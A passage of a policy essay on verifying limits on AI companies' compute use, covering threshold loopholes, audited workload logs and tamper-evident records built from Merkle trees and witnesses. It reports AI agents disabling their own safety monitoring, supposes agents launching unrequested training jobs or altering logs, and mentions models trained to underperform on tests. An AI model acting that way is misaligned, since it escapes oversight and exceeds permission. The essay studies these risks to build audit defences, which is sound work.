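1. Count all the compute and technical costs of a project, so that developers cannot shift work into exempt categories.
2. Leave out open models and data that the developer obtained free from others. Their history is often impossible to trace, and anyone can use them. The developer's own recent releases may still need to count, or it could publish a half-finished model and then exclude it.
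3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, so that thresholds do not discourage it.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require itemised reports, with reasons for each estimate and exemption, that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute. Human-written data is expensive but needs no compute, while synthetic data is cheap but needs a lot.
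7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as their main example of a misleading total. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of training R1, V3's teacher model. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches.

The third principle is the hardest to apply. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety work because the same training can make a model both safer and more capable. Casper and colleagues recognise this problem and would require a justification that an auditor can check. The first principle is also difficult in practice, because several models may benefit from the same experiment and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

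### Staying below a threshold legally

A developer can hide the size of a run by splitting it between cloud providers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could make a model more capable without taking it over a compute threshold, so the developer may not need to hide the run's size.

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is heavy fine-tuning. If a rule counts only the original training run, a developer can stop just below the threshold and continue training under another name. The EU and California close this gap by counting later training too. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. By their calculation, 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 2%, the smallest improvement they could reliably distinguish from chance. But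 they also cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, so their cut-off would miss some important cases.

Reusing a model can save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related techniques can reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to a factor of ten. A developer could train a powerful teacher, never release it, and sell a student whose training compute stays below the threshold. They suggest regulating any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for such models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases publicly, which could include the teacher.

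Developers can also add parameters to a trained model and then continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which this saved 20% to 76% of the compute, and they would lower the EU threshold for such models to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or even 2 × 10²⁴. However, many of those experiments used small, old models such as BERT and GPT-2, so the savings may differ for frontier models.

The fourth technique is to use more compute for each answer, for example by having the model produce many solutions and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. They would therefore treat a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as one trained with 10²⁶ if it used 1,000 times the normal inference compute per request. This rule would be hard to apply when customers choose how much inference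 to pay for. The cost of each answer also limits how widely developers can use the technique.

### What training totals miss

These techniques support a broader objection to training totals. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, and that smaller models often outperformed larger ones. Erben and colleagues agree that the link has weakened. They estimate that Meta used about 1% as much compute to fine-tune Llama 3 as it did for the main training run, compared with DeepSeek's 20% for R1. In one experiment, fine-tuning with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%.

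Erben and colleagues still defend thresholds as a way to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator can know a model's compute before training starts but can test its capabilities only afterwards, and a developer can train a model to do badly on the tests. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because they think the current one covers too many models that are no longer at the frontier.

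This is a good argument for using training totals to choose which models to examine. It is a much weaker argument for a cap meant to stop models from becoming more capable, since a developer could keep improving its methods while staying under the cap.

A limit on a share of the whole fleet leaves fewer gaps than a limit on a model's training total, because failed experiments, teacher models, synthetic data and inference all use chip-hours, whether or not they count towards that total.

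## Logging each workload and publishing the totals

To check a limit on the share of the fleet used for a particular purpose, a verifier has to know what each job was for. Chip counts and FLOP totals don't show this, so the developer has to record it. The most detailed current plan for doing so is called verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland argued for it on 10 November 2026, and a week later Dean and Larsen described how a company could implement it. Under the plan, the company logs every workload, classifies each one by purpose and publishes the totals, and an outside auditor verifies them.

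### The log

Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a database of all the compute it uses. Every entry gives the workload's chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of workload.

| Workload | User | Content | Links and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job; any jobs and agents that the job started |
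| External inference (serving customers) | Customer's API key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the traffic feeds into training |
| Internal inference (the company's own use of its models) | API key | Model, tokens, transcript | Research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript | The workloads it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies the account behind a request. Internal inference includes evaluations, coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

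An auditor can use the chip type and time window to check the log against the chip register. If the register lists 60,000 H100s, the entries for any one hour cannot add up to more than 60,000 H100-hours. If they add up to 52,000, either 8,000 chips were idle or somebody left work out of the log. The proposed fields don't include the site or the chips' serial numbers, so an auditor could not tell from the log alone which building to visit. A site field would be easy to add.

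The auditor can use the user field to check who ran a workload. For a research job, it identifies an owner, who can explain the job in an interview. For a customer's workload, it records a key that should match a contract and invoices. If the key doesn't match, the "customer" may be the company's own research team.

The auditor can use the model and the number of tokens to estimate how much computing an inference job should have needed. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate a billion tokens, which would take one H100 about 220 hours at peak speed. Inference usually runs far below peak speed, so an entry of 2,000 chip-hours would be plausible. An entry of 20,000 would mean the chips ran at about 1% of their peak, and the auditor should compare it with other entries for the same model. The auditor can also tell from the model's name whether staff are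 using a system before its release. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, customers use a model called m5 while an internal job uses "m6-preview".

Code, datasets and transcripts are the most direct evidence of a job's purpose, and they also help to check other fields in the log. If a customer's conversations are logged as not feeding into training, but the same text appears in a training job's dataset, one of the two entries is wrong. A transcript can also show that a supposed customer spends all day producing graded maths problems, which look a lot like training data.

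Each monitoring entry links to the workloads it covered, so the auditor can see which workloads had no monitor. In the sample log, a customer's job and a misuse classifier both list 41 million tokens, as expected if the classifier processed the whole job. If a classifier had processed ten times as many tokens as the jobs it was monitoring, the auditor would want to know what else it was used for.

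The links between agents and jobs matter because an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, can start research jobs without a person submitting them. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix an evaluation script, and the agent also starts a training job on 400 chips for six hours. The links keep an auditor from mistaking those 2,400 chip-hours for the engineer's own research, because the job's entry names the agent, the agent's entry lists the job, and the transcript shows that the engineer never asked for it. The auditor can trace any job back through a chain of agents to the person who requested the work. If there is no such person, an AI system may have used the chips without permission. The AI Futures Project thinks companies may need contingency plans for catching a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to its data centre.

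This works only if the logging software writes the links itself and the agent cannot edit them. A job that an agent ran outside the logging system would appear in the accounts only as a gap between the logged hours and the fleet's capacity.

### Deciding which work advances capabilities

The company then sorts the entries using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Capabilities work therefore includes data filtering, and internal inference that supports experiments or training. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can use compute labelled as non-capabilities work to advance capabilities by a large amount.

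Suppose a safety team trains a model to notice and report its own mistakes. The model becomes more honest, but it also gets better at long programming tasks. Under the rule, the whole job would count as capabilities work.

Another team tests whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. The test doesn't count as capabilities work if only the staff who assess risk use the result. It does count if researchers use the scores to choose between two training methods, because it is then an experiment to improve algorithms. The code and the chip-hours are identical in both cases, so the auditor has to find out who used the results.

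Engineers also look for ways to compress a model so that it needs fewer chips per customer. Dean and Larsen's rule counts this as capabilities work, though the company might want to log it under serving customers because it is done for them. It is research on algorithms, and the same technique would also let the company run its own research agents on fewer chips. The AI Futures Project names such efficiency gains as a weakness even of a rule that reserves all compute for outside customers.

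The rule could be less strict in practice than on paper. Dean and Larsen define non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, so a reviewer has to decide how much is too much. The effects could add up. The AI Futures Project modelled a 25% allocation to safety research and assumed that this research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the fleet on them directly. By that ratio, a company spending 11% of its fleet on non-capabilities research would gain the equivalent of another 2% spent on capabilities.

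Under a cap, a strict rule also makes safety projects that happen to make models more capable compete for chips with projects that have no safety benefit. The exemption that Casper and colleagues propose has the same drawback.

The AI Futures Project's August plan avoids most of this sorting by requiring companies to publish their safety research. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would pay for all the compute and share the results with its competitors. The plan starts with a small minimum for safety research, such as 5% of compute, so that little is lost if companies misuse all of it. If the arrangement works, the minimum rises to the full 25%. Companies may withhold some material, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers can ask the auditors for further redactions. But researchers may still avoid using the company's best models and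 code in work they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to the systems it is meant to make safe.

Sorting every job by hand would be impractical. If the example fleet runs 50,000 research jobs in a fortnight and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each, the work would take more than 200 people working full time. But compute use is usually very uneven, because one training run can occupy thousands of chips. Four or five people could therefore review the 1,000 largest jobs and leave the rest to a classifier, with random checks. The auditor would then have to look for large jobs that somebody had split into small ones.

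### Unretained data, idle chips and rented compute

Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. For these customers, Dean and Larsen's log omits the transcript but keeps the other fields. An auditor can still check that the customer exists, pays a normal price and is independent of the developer, but cannot see what the customer used the model for. A contractor could use such an account to generate training data. The proposal makes the same exception for internal inference, which is harder to justify because a company can choose the retention terms for its own staff.

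Where the company does keep customer data, the flag for training use can change after the log entry is complete. A developer might train in March on conversations from January, after reporting the January chip-hours as ordinary customer service. It would then have to correct the old report or count the hours in the period when it trains on the data. Dean and Larsen also count traffic that the company paraphrases before training on it, which is much harder to trace than a copy. Under the simpler August plan, companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. A ban is easier to audit than a count because the auditor only has to find one violation, rather than establish how much data the company used.

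Idle time covers downtime, spare chips kept ready to replace failed ones, and new racks that have not started work. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company estimates idle time after classifying its workloads. Each idle chip needs its own evidence, because subtracting the logged hours from the total would count every unexplained chip-hour as idle, even if the chip was running an unlogged workload. If the example developer claims 7,000 idle chips, it might produce a list of 2,000 spares, repair tickets for 3,000, and delivery records for 2,000 that are waiting for network cables.

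The log covers all the compute a company uses, including rented chips. Use of another company's models is harder to track, because the buyer rents no chips and the seller records the work as serving customers. Suppose two developers with fleets of the same size each spend 24% of their compute on capabilities. If each moved research inference worth 5% of its fleet onto the other's models, both could report 19% while doing the same research. Lifland therefore wants auditors to check whether a company is using other companies' models for its own research.

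### The published report

Dean and Larsen describe a company that is not slowing down, and the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities. The table converts both examples into chip-hours for the example fleet over 14 days.

| Use | Share before | Million chip-hours | Share after | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 | 51% | 17.1 |
| Customer traffic later trained on | 2% | 0.7 | 1% | 0.3 |
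| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 1.3 | 11% | 3.7 |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 21.5 | 19% | 6.4 |
| Other research | 4% | 1.3 | 11% | 3.7 |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 | 7% | 2.4 |
| Total | 100% | 33.6 | 100% | 33.6 |

The capabilities share includes the traffic the company trains on, so it falls from 66% to 20%. The table has no line for unexplained chip-hours. Dean and Larsen instead want the report to discuss possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and to estimate the error rate. A separate line for unexplained chip-hours would be better, because a column that adds up to exactly 100% makes the figures look more certain than they are.

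The report would also explain the method and give the rates for converting between chips. It would describe randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, so that outside researchers could challenge doubtful labels. Dean and Larsen expect the duty to publish would lead to more checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not signing a false statement. The duty would not stop executives who were willing to lie, or employees who hid work from them.

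The "other research" line deserves as much scrutiny as the capabilities line. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In a scenario where development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces the chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest a company could do real harm by overstating its safety research, even if its capabilities figure were accurate.

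### What the auditor checks

Besides looking for hidden compute, the auditor has to check the company's labels. One way is to draw a random sample of entries weighted by chip-hours, read the code and transcripts, classify each job independently and compare the result with the company's label. Suppose the auditor samples 300 entries from the lines for customers, classifiers and other research in the "after" example, and finds that 9 were capabilities work. Those lines make up 73% of the fleet, so the best estimate is that mislabelled work adds about 2 percentage points to the capabilities share. Given sampling error, the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 4 points, which would make the capabilities share 21% to 24% instead of 20%.

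An auditor can do this only with access to the company's internal systems. The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access. The lower levels include public documents and answers to set questions, and the higher ones include employee-level access, a permanent place inside the company, and devices that record network traffic. METR, an evaluation group, has already had roughly employee-level access at Anthropic. An auditor with that access should be able to read code and transcripts, but can't see what happens on chips that the company's own systems don't list.

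An audit can fail if a company hides compute, labels workloads falsely or moves work to outside providers. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade the method. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure.

That 6% is Dean and Larsen's estimate of how well a proposed system would work, not a trial result. It depends on the added measures working against people trying to defeat them. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail. Work moved to outside providers is probably the hardest part of the error to bound, because it leaves no unexplained hours on the company's own chips.

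Even if the estimate is right, it is too coarse for the promise in the example. An error of 6% of the fleet is 2 million chip-hours a fortnight, the capacity of 6,000 chips. A developer that declared 19% might be at 25%. To show that it was under 20%, it would have to declare no more than 14%. If the 6% instead applies to the declared figure, a declared 19% could be as much as 20.1%, which is still over the limit.

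But the same error matters much less to the slowdown itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour stays the same, cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 20% of the fleet slows progress to 58% of its earlier speed. If the true share is 26%, progress slows to 66% of its earlier speed. An audit with this error could therefore confirm that a company had slowed down a great deal, but not that it had kept to an exact limit.

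### What companies already publish

The closest thing to such a disclosure so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, which divides the company's compute spending by purpose. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion for the first half of the year went to research and development, with an estimated share of less than a third going to serving customers. This breakdown resembles Dean and Larsen's "before" example more than their "after" one.

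The filing has one advantage over a voluntary report, because a company can face legal liability for false statements to investors. But it is much less detailed. It covers six months instead of two weeks, and its research figure doesn't separate capabilities from safety. It also reports dollars rather than chip-hours. An hour on an old chip can cost far less than an hour on a new one, so the shares of chip-hours may be quite different from the shares of spending.

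Financial figures can still help an auditor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the same six months as $16.286 billion. If less than a third of the compute bill went on serving customers, the company took in more than five dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on that compute. Suppose a company later reported that it had doubled the chip-hours for customers, but its revenue hardly moved. It might have cut its prices, given more away for free, or relabelled some of its research as customer use.

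Anthropic separately estimated that safety work took 6% of its research compute in one week of July. If research still took more than half of all compute, safety work took between 3% and 6% of the total, close to the 4% for other research in Dean and Larsen's "before" example.

The AI Futures Project reports that many companies have begun to share information relevant to risk with METR. Public disclosure used to go further in some respects. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how compute, data and architecture affect capabilities. Those publications helped outsiders understand individual models and trends, but they did not account for a company's whole fleet.

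### The case for disclosure

Plans for slowing AI development differ widely, and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. Lifland argues that nearly all such plans depend on audited totals, and the same argument applies to individual log entries. To verify a deployment lag, which bars a company from using its newest models for AI research, an auditor has to know which model every internal job used and which jobs were really for customers. To verify that every AI agent has a monitor, the auditor needs the log's links between monitors and workloads.

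Lifland also thinks that delaying large training runs would not be enough. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, and the company could apply them all at once when it got permission to train. Others could also steal the unused algorithms. To prevent this build-up, a rule has to limit the many smaller experiments, which are visible only in a complete log.

The choice between compute caps and deployment lags is still open. Evan Hubinger, whose idea inspired the AI Futures Project's proposal for published safety research, would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would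 delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They don't expect this to be enough, and would use the year to prepare stronger measures.

Compute figures are also harder for a government to abuse than judgments about risk. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit applies equally to every company, so officials could not easily use it to punish a company they disliked. This advantage shrinks if the result depends on how an auditor classifies borderline research.

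### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Cost is a weak objection to keeping the log. Even 200 full-time reviewers at $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year, about a third of one per cent of Anthropic's compute bill at the rate of early 2026. Delays to research would be a bigger problem if staff had to document every small experiment, which is a good reason for software to fill in most of the fields.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because the auditor has to read code, datasets and transcripts that competitors want to see, and some of the transcripts belong to customers. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do part of the auditing, because a company can shut down an AI auditor and erase its memory afterwards. The company would have to trust the AI auditor's supplier, and the auditor's employer would have to trust the company not to tamper with it. Publishing the totals reveals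 much less, and Anthropic's share filing already contains rough totals.

Gaming is the hardest of the three to prevent because it does not require anyone to lie. Once a limit applies, managers learn which labels keep a project under it and which tasks they can buy from outside. Dean and Larsen consider outside compute and misclassified research especially prone to this, and want each report to state that the company is doing neither. Companies have a strong incentive to game the limit. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself, and it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A company in that position will probably resolve most doubtful cases in its own favour, so the auditor should choose which borderline jobs to review and make the final decision on how to label them.

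## Making logs and data records hard to alter

An auditor who reviews a borderline job needs to see what the developer first wrote about it, but several parties might want to change that record. An employee might delete the record of a private project. If managers learn near the end of a fortnight that work on stronger models has reached 21% of the fleet, they might tell somebody to relabel a few large jobs. An intruder who has copied model weights will want to remove the traces. A state involved in the deception can order the company to rewrite the whole log.

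An AI agent with administrator rights, which let it change any file on a system, could also alter logs and data records without being asked to. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two recent incidents in which AI agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Ordinary access controls help against some of these. A developer can keep the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones, and give no agent or researcher an account there. Such controls make a log tamper-resistant, meaning hard to alter, but they do little against managers or a state, who can give orders to the machine's administrators. The log therefore also has to be tamper-evident, meaning that any alteration can be detected afterwards, which requires a small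 piece of evidence that the developer cannot reach.

### From a single hash to a deposited root

The logging software first hashes each entry as soon as it is complete. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes however long the entry is. If an entry is short and predictable, an outsider who suspects that it reads "400 chips, six hours" can hash that text and see whether the hashes match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and storing the number with the entry.

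Next, the software can chain the hashes. Each new link is the hash of the previous link combined with the new entry's hash, so an edit to entry 3 changes every link from the third onwards. The last link therefore depends on every entry. But anyone who controls the log can edit entry 3 and recompute all the later links in seconds. A chain is also clumsy to check, because the developer has to supply nearly 50,000 hashes to show that entry 3 belongs to a chain of 50,000 entries.

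A Merkle tree needs far fewer. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. For a log of eight entries, the tree looks like this, where h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together:

```
                     root
              /                \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
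      / \       / \        / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose entry 3 records a training job that used 2,400 chip-hours, and the auditor already holds the root. To prove that the log includes the entry, the developer gives the auditor the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root, the entry was in the log when the developer computed the root. The auditor can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

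Suppose somebody changes 2,400 to 240. This changes h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and the root. To make the edited entry match the old root, the developer would have to find false values for the three other hashes used to compute it, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. If the auditor kept all the old hashes, it can also locate the edit in three comparisons, because the old and new trees differ at h1234, then at h34, then at h3.

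The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size. For 50,000 entries it takes 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies a public logging system called Certificate Transparency, includes a safeguard that a home-made log could easily lack. It requires one byte in front of an entry before hashing and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

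The developer then signs the root, together with the time and the number of entries, using a private key. The signature prevents the developer from later denying that the root was its own. Anyone who steals the key can sign false roots, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping signing keys inside an enclosure that erases them if someone tries to break in.

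Finally, the developer deposits the signed root with an outside party, which records the arrival time by its own clock. The chief executive or an agent with administrator rights can change an entry unnoticed only until the root covering it is deposited. Daily deposits at midnight leave most of a day to change an entry from the morning, while hourly deposits leave at most an hour. Over the fortnight, hourly deposits produce 336 roots, which take up about 11 kilobytes before signatures.

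The parties should fix the times in advance, because a developer that could choose them would wait until it had cleaned up its records. They should also limit the delay before an entry is added to the tree. Certificate Transparency logs have such a limit, but they may also give readers a root as old as that limit. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice that limit before anyone can audit it.

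The outside party holds only roots, so the developer still has to keep the records. If the developer says it has lost an entry, the auditor can show that the entry existed but not what it contained. The sensible rule is to treat the hours as unexplained for any entry the developer cannot produce.

A log that nobody can edit still needs a way to correct honest mistakes. The developer can add a new entry that refers to the old one and gives the reason for the change. A company would do this if it reported the chip-hours for customer conversations as ordinary service and later trained on those conversations. Both entries stay in the log, so an auditor can notice if corrections tend to move work out of the capabilities category just before a report is due.

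### Proving that a log has only grown

The auditor soon holds many roots and has to check that each later one comes from the same log, with entries only added to the end. A consistency proof lets the auditor check this with a few hashes instead of downloading the whole log and rebuilding the tree.

Suppose the log had six entries at two o'clock and eight at three. The two o'clock root was the hash of h1234 and h56. At three, the developer supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor first combines h1234 with h56 and checks that the result equals the two o'clock root. It then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, combines h1234 with h5678, and checks that the result equals the three o'clock root. Because the same h1234 and h56 lead to both roots, the first six entries cannot have changed in between. If somebody had edited entry 3 at half past two, no value of h1234 would produce both roots. For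 50,000 entries, such a proof takes at most 17 hashes.

Certificate Transparency has used this method for years. A certificate is a signed file that a browser uses to confirm it has reached the real website. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false ones. The break-in led to public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs.

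A one-bit error can make one of these logs unusable. On 30 June 2021, an independent monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 and computed a root that did not match the signed one. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), the monitor's developer, Andrew Ayer, traces the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, where the hash that went into the tree differed from the correct one by a single bit. The probable cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required an entry whose hash equalled the faulty value. Browsers stopped relying on Yeti 2022, as they had with seven earlier logs that failed. A sister log was retired in July 2025 after unrecoverable errors, according to *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025).

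An auditor can tell from a mismatched root that a compute log has been corrupted, but not whether a particle struck a memory chip or a manager relabelled a training run. The web can tolerate the loss of a certificate log because each certificate has receipts from several logs. A developer could likewise send every entry to two logs on separate machines with different administrators. If one log breaks, the auditor can compare the damaged entry with the other copy to see whether they differ by a single bit or have different labels.

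### Showing different logs to different readers

A dishonest operator can pass every one of these checks by keeping two logs. Suppose a developer shows its own government a log that lists a 20-day training run as capabilities work, and shows a foreign inspectorate another that lists it as serving customers. Both logs only ever grow and have valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. If they compare roots for the same number of entries, they will find two different roots, both signed by the developer. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot by itself detect such a split, so they treat each log as a trusted third party and leave the exchange of roots to other mechanisms.

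A witness is an outside party that signs a log's root only after checking that it is consistent with every earlier root it signed. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to establish that a log is append-only, meaning that entries can be added but never removed or changed. Detecting a split, in which the log shows conflicting roots to different parties, takes several witnesses. If a root needs signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. If three signatures were enough, a single dishonest witness could make the split possible.

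The witnesses have to be independent of one another. Docker's security advisory *CVE-2026-49834* describes verification software that was supposed to require evidence from several logs but counted multiple entries from the same log towards the total, so a single compromised log could satisfy the requirement. An auditor should therefore count organisations rather than signatures, and check who controls each organisation.

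Public witness networks are still new. Google's TrustFabric team has placed 15 purpose-built devices with custodians, but the network still depends on that one team's reputation. In the first half of 2026, the team (on transparency.dev) and another operator (in IPng's *Certificate Transparency*) both said they were still preparing their production witnesses.

A compute log may not need a public network, because rival AI companies could sign each other's roots. Witnesses never see what the entries contain, so signing would not reveal research secrets. Witnesses would learn the number of entries, which roughly indicates how many jobs a competitor runs, but the developer could disguise this by adding blank entries. Rivals also have a good reason not to help one another cheat. States could hold each other's roots too, although a government that wanted to deceive would be a poor witness for its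 own companies.

### False entries and missing entries

Like any commitment, a deposited root protects a false label as faithfully as a true one.

Certificate Transparency has had the same problem. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate company called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's IP addresses without Cloudflare's permission. The public logs recorded the certificates as intended. But Cloudflare, which runs such logs and a monitoring service for its customers, didn't notice them until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its monitoring service did not send alerts for IP address certificates, its filters were too crude for the number of certificates it had to review, and the company had not turned on alerts for all of its domains.

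Anyone may read the web's certificate logs, and millions of site owners would recognise a false entry in their own name. The monitoring company SSLMate keeps the contents of all the logs in a 51-terabyte database, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. A compute log has to stay confidential, which leaves most of the checking to a single auditor. Customers could help a little if the developer gave each of them the entries for its own account, with inclusion proofs, to compare with its bills, but nobody outside the company could recognise a false research entry.

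A log also gives no evidence of a job that nobody entered. The twelve certificates were discovered only because Fina had chosen to log them, and Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but most of the programs that use Cloudflare's address accept them. AI chips likewise run a job whether or not it is logged.

Sequence numbers reduce this gap slightly. The scheduling software gives every job the next number before it starts, so if the log jumps from 4,116 to 4,118, the developer has to explain what happened to job 4,117. This is most useful for detecting entries removed before the hourly deposit, because the Merkle tree protects the order afterwards. A job started without the scheduler never gets a number.

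Regular heartbeats also reveal when a server stops reporting. Every server writes a short record at fixed intervals, listing the job on each of its chips or marking the chip as idle. A server that misses its heartbeats may have lost power, or somebody may have disconnected it from the log to run something else. If the example fleet has eight chips per server and each server reports every five minutes, the log receives about 50 million heartbeats a fortnight, and proving that one of them is in the log still takes only 26 hashes.

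An auditor cannot ignore even brief gaps in the heartbeats. If servers sent no heartbeats for 1% of the time, 336,000 chip-hours would be unaccounted for. The developer in the example can leave at most 320,000 unexplained and still prove that it kept its promise.

But the heartbeat software runs on the developer's own machines, and anyone who controls them can make it report a busy chip as idle. The hashes would preserve this false report too. To detect it, the auditor needs evidence from an instrument the developer does not control, such as an independent power meter.

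### Committing to training data

The same tools work on datasets. The example model from earlier trains on 40 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes per token is 160 terabytes of text. The developer can split this into 160,000 files of one gigabyte, hash each file, build a tree over the hashes and deposit the root. At one gigabyte a second, a single processor core could hash all the files in under two days, and a hundred cores could do it in half an hour. An auditor can later ask for any file and use 18 hashes to check that it belonged to the dataset.

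The timing of the deposit matters as much as it does for the log. A developer that deposits the root before training must commit to the dataset's contents before it knows what an auditor will ask. If it deposits the root afterwards, it can assemble a clean dataset that the model was never trained on.

A root doesn't show where the text came from, so the developer also needs a manifest that lists the sources, when and on what terms it obtained them, and every filter it applied. For each processing step, the manifest gives one hash for the input, one for the code and settings, and one for the output. The output hash of each step must equal the input hash of the next. If someone added a collection of chat transcripts between filtering and training, the two hashes would no longer match.

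The last records in the chain cover the model itself. During a long run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. A checkpoint's record can contain hashes of its weights, the previous checkpoint, and the data files used in between. The developer deposits these records as training proceeds. Suppose the developer claims that it never trains on customer conversations, and an auditor doubts this a year later. The auditor can pick a checkpoint, ask for the files listed in its record, and search them for conversations that appear in the inference log. By then the developer can't remove files from the record, though it could have left them out when it made the deposit. Verifying that the listed files produced those weights requires re-running part of the training.

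Searches have to use the text itself. If the developer deletes one space from a conversation, its hash changes completely, so comparing hashes finds exact copies but not versions that a model has paraphrased.

### Bills of materials for models

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials lists a model's datasets, base model, training settings and software. Two of the main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI, but few developers fill them in. Model cards are more common, but these are descriptions that the model's creators write by hand and nobody can verify.

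In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that produces a model's bill of materials while training the model. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings but cannot run any code on the platform. A worker program downloads the files into an isolated container, trains the model there and records the software environment. It then hashes the inputs and outputs with SHA-256, writes a signed record linking them, and produces a signed bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures, or upload a file to see whether it matches the recorded hash.

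The platform added 0.39 seconds (3%) to a 13-second training job and 0.38 seconds (less than 0.2%) to a 231-second one. The added time hardly depends on how long training lasts, because the platform does this work once, at the end. Larger files would take longer to hash, but hashing even the 40-trillion-token dataset would take a trivial amount of computing compared with the 67 million chip-hours of training.

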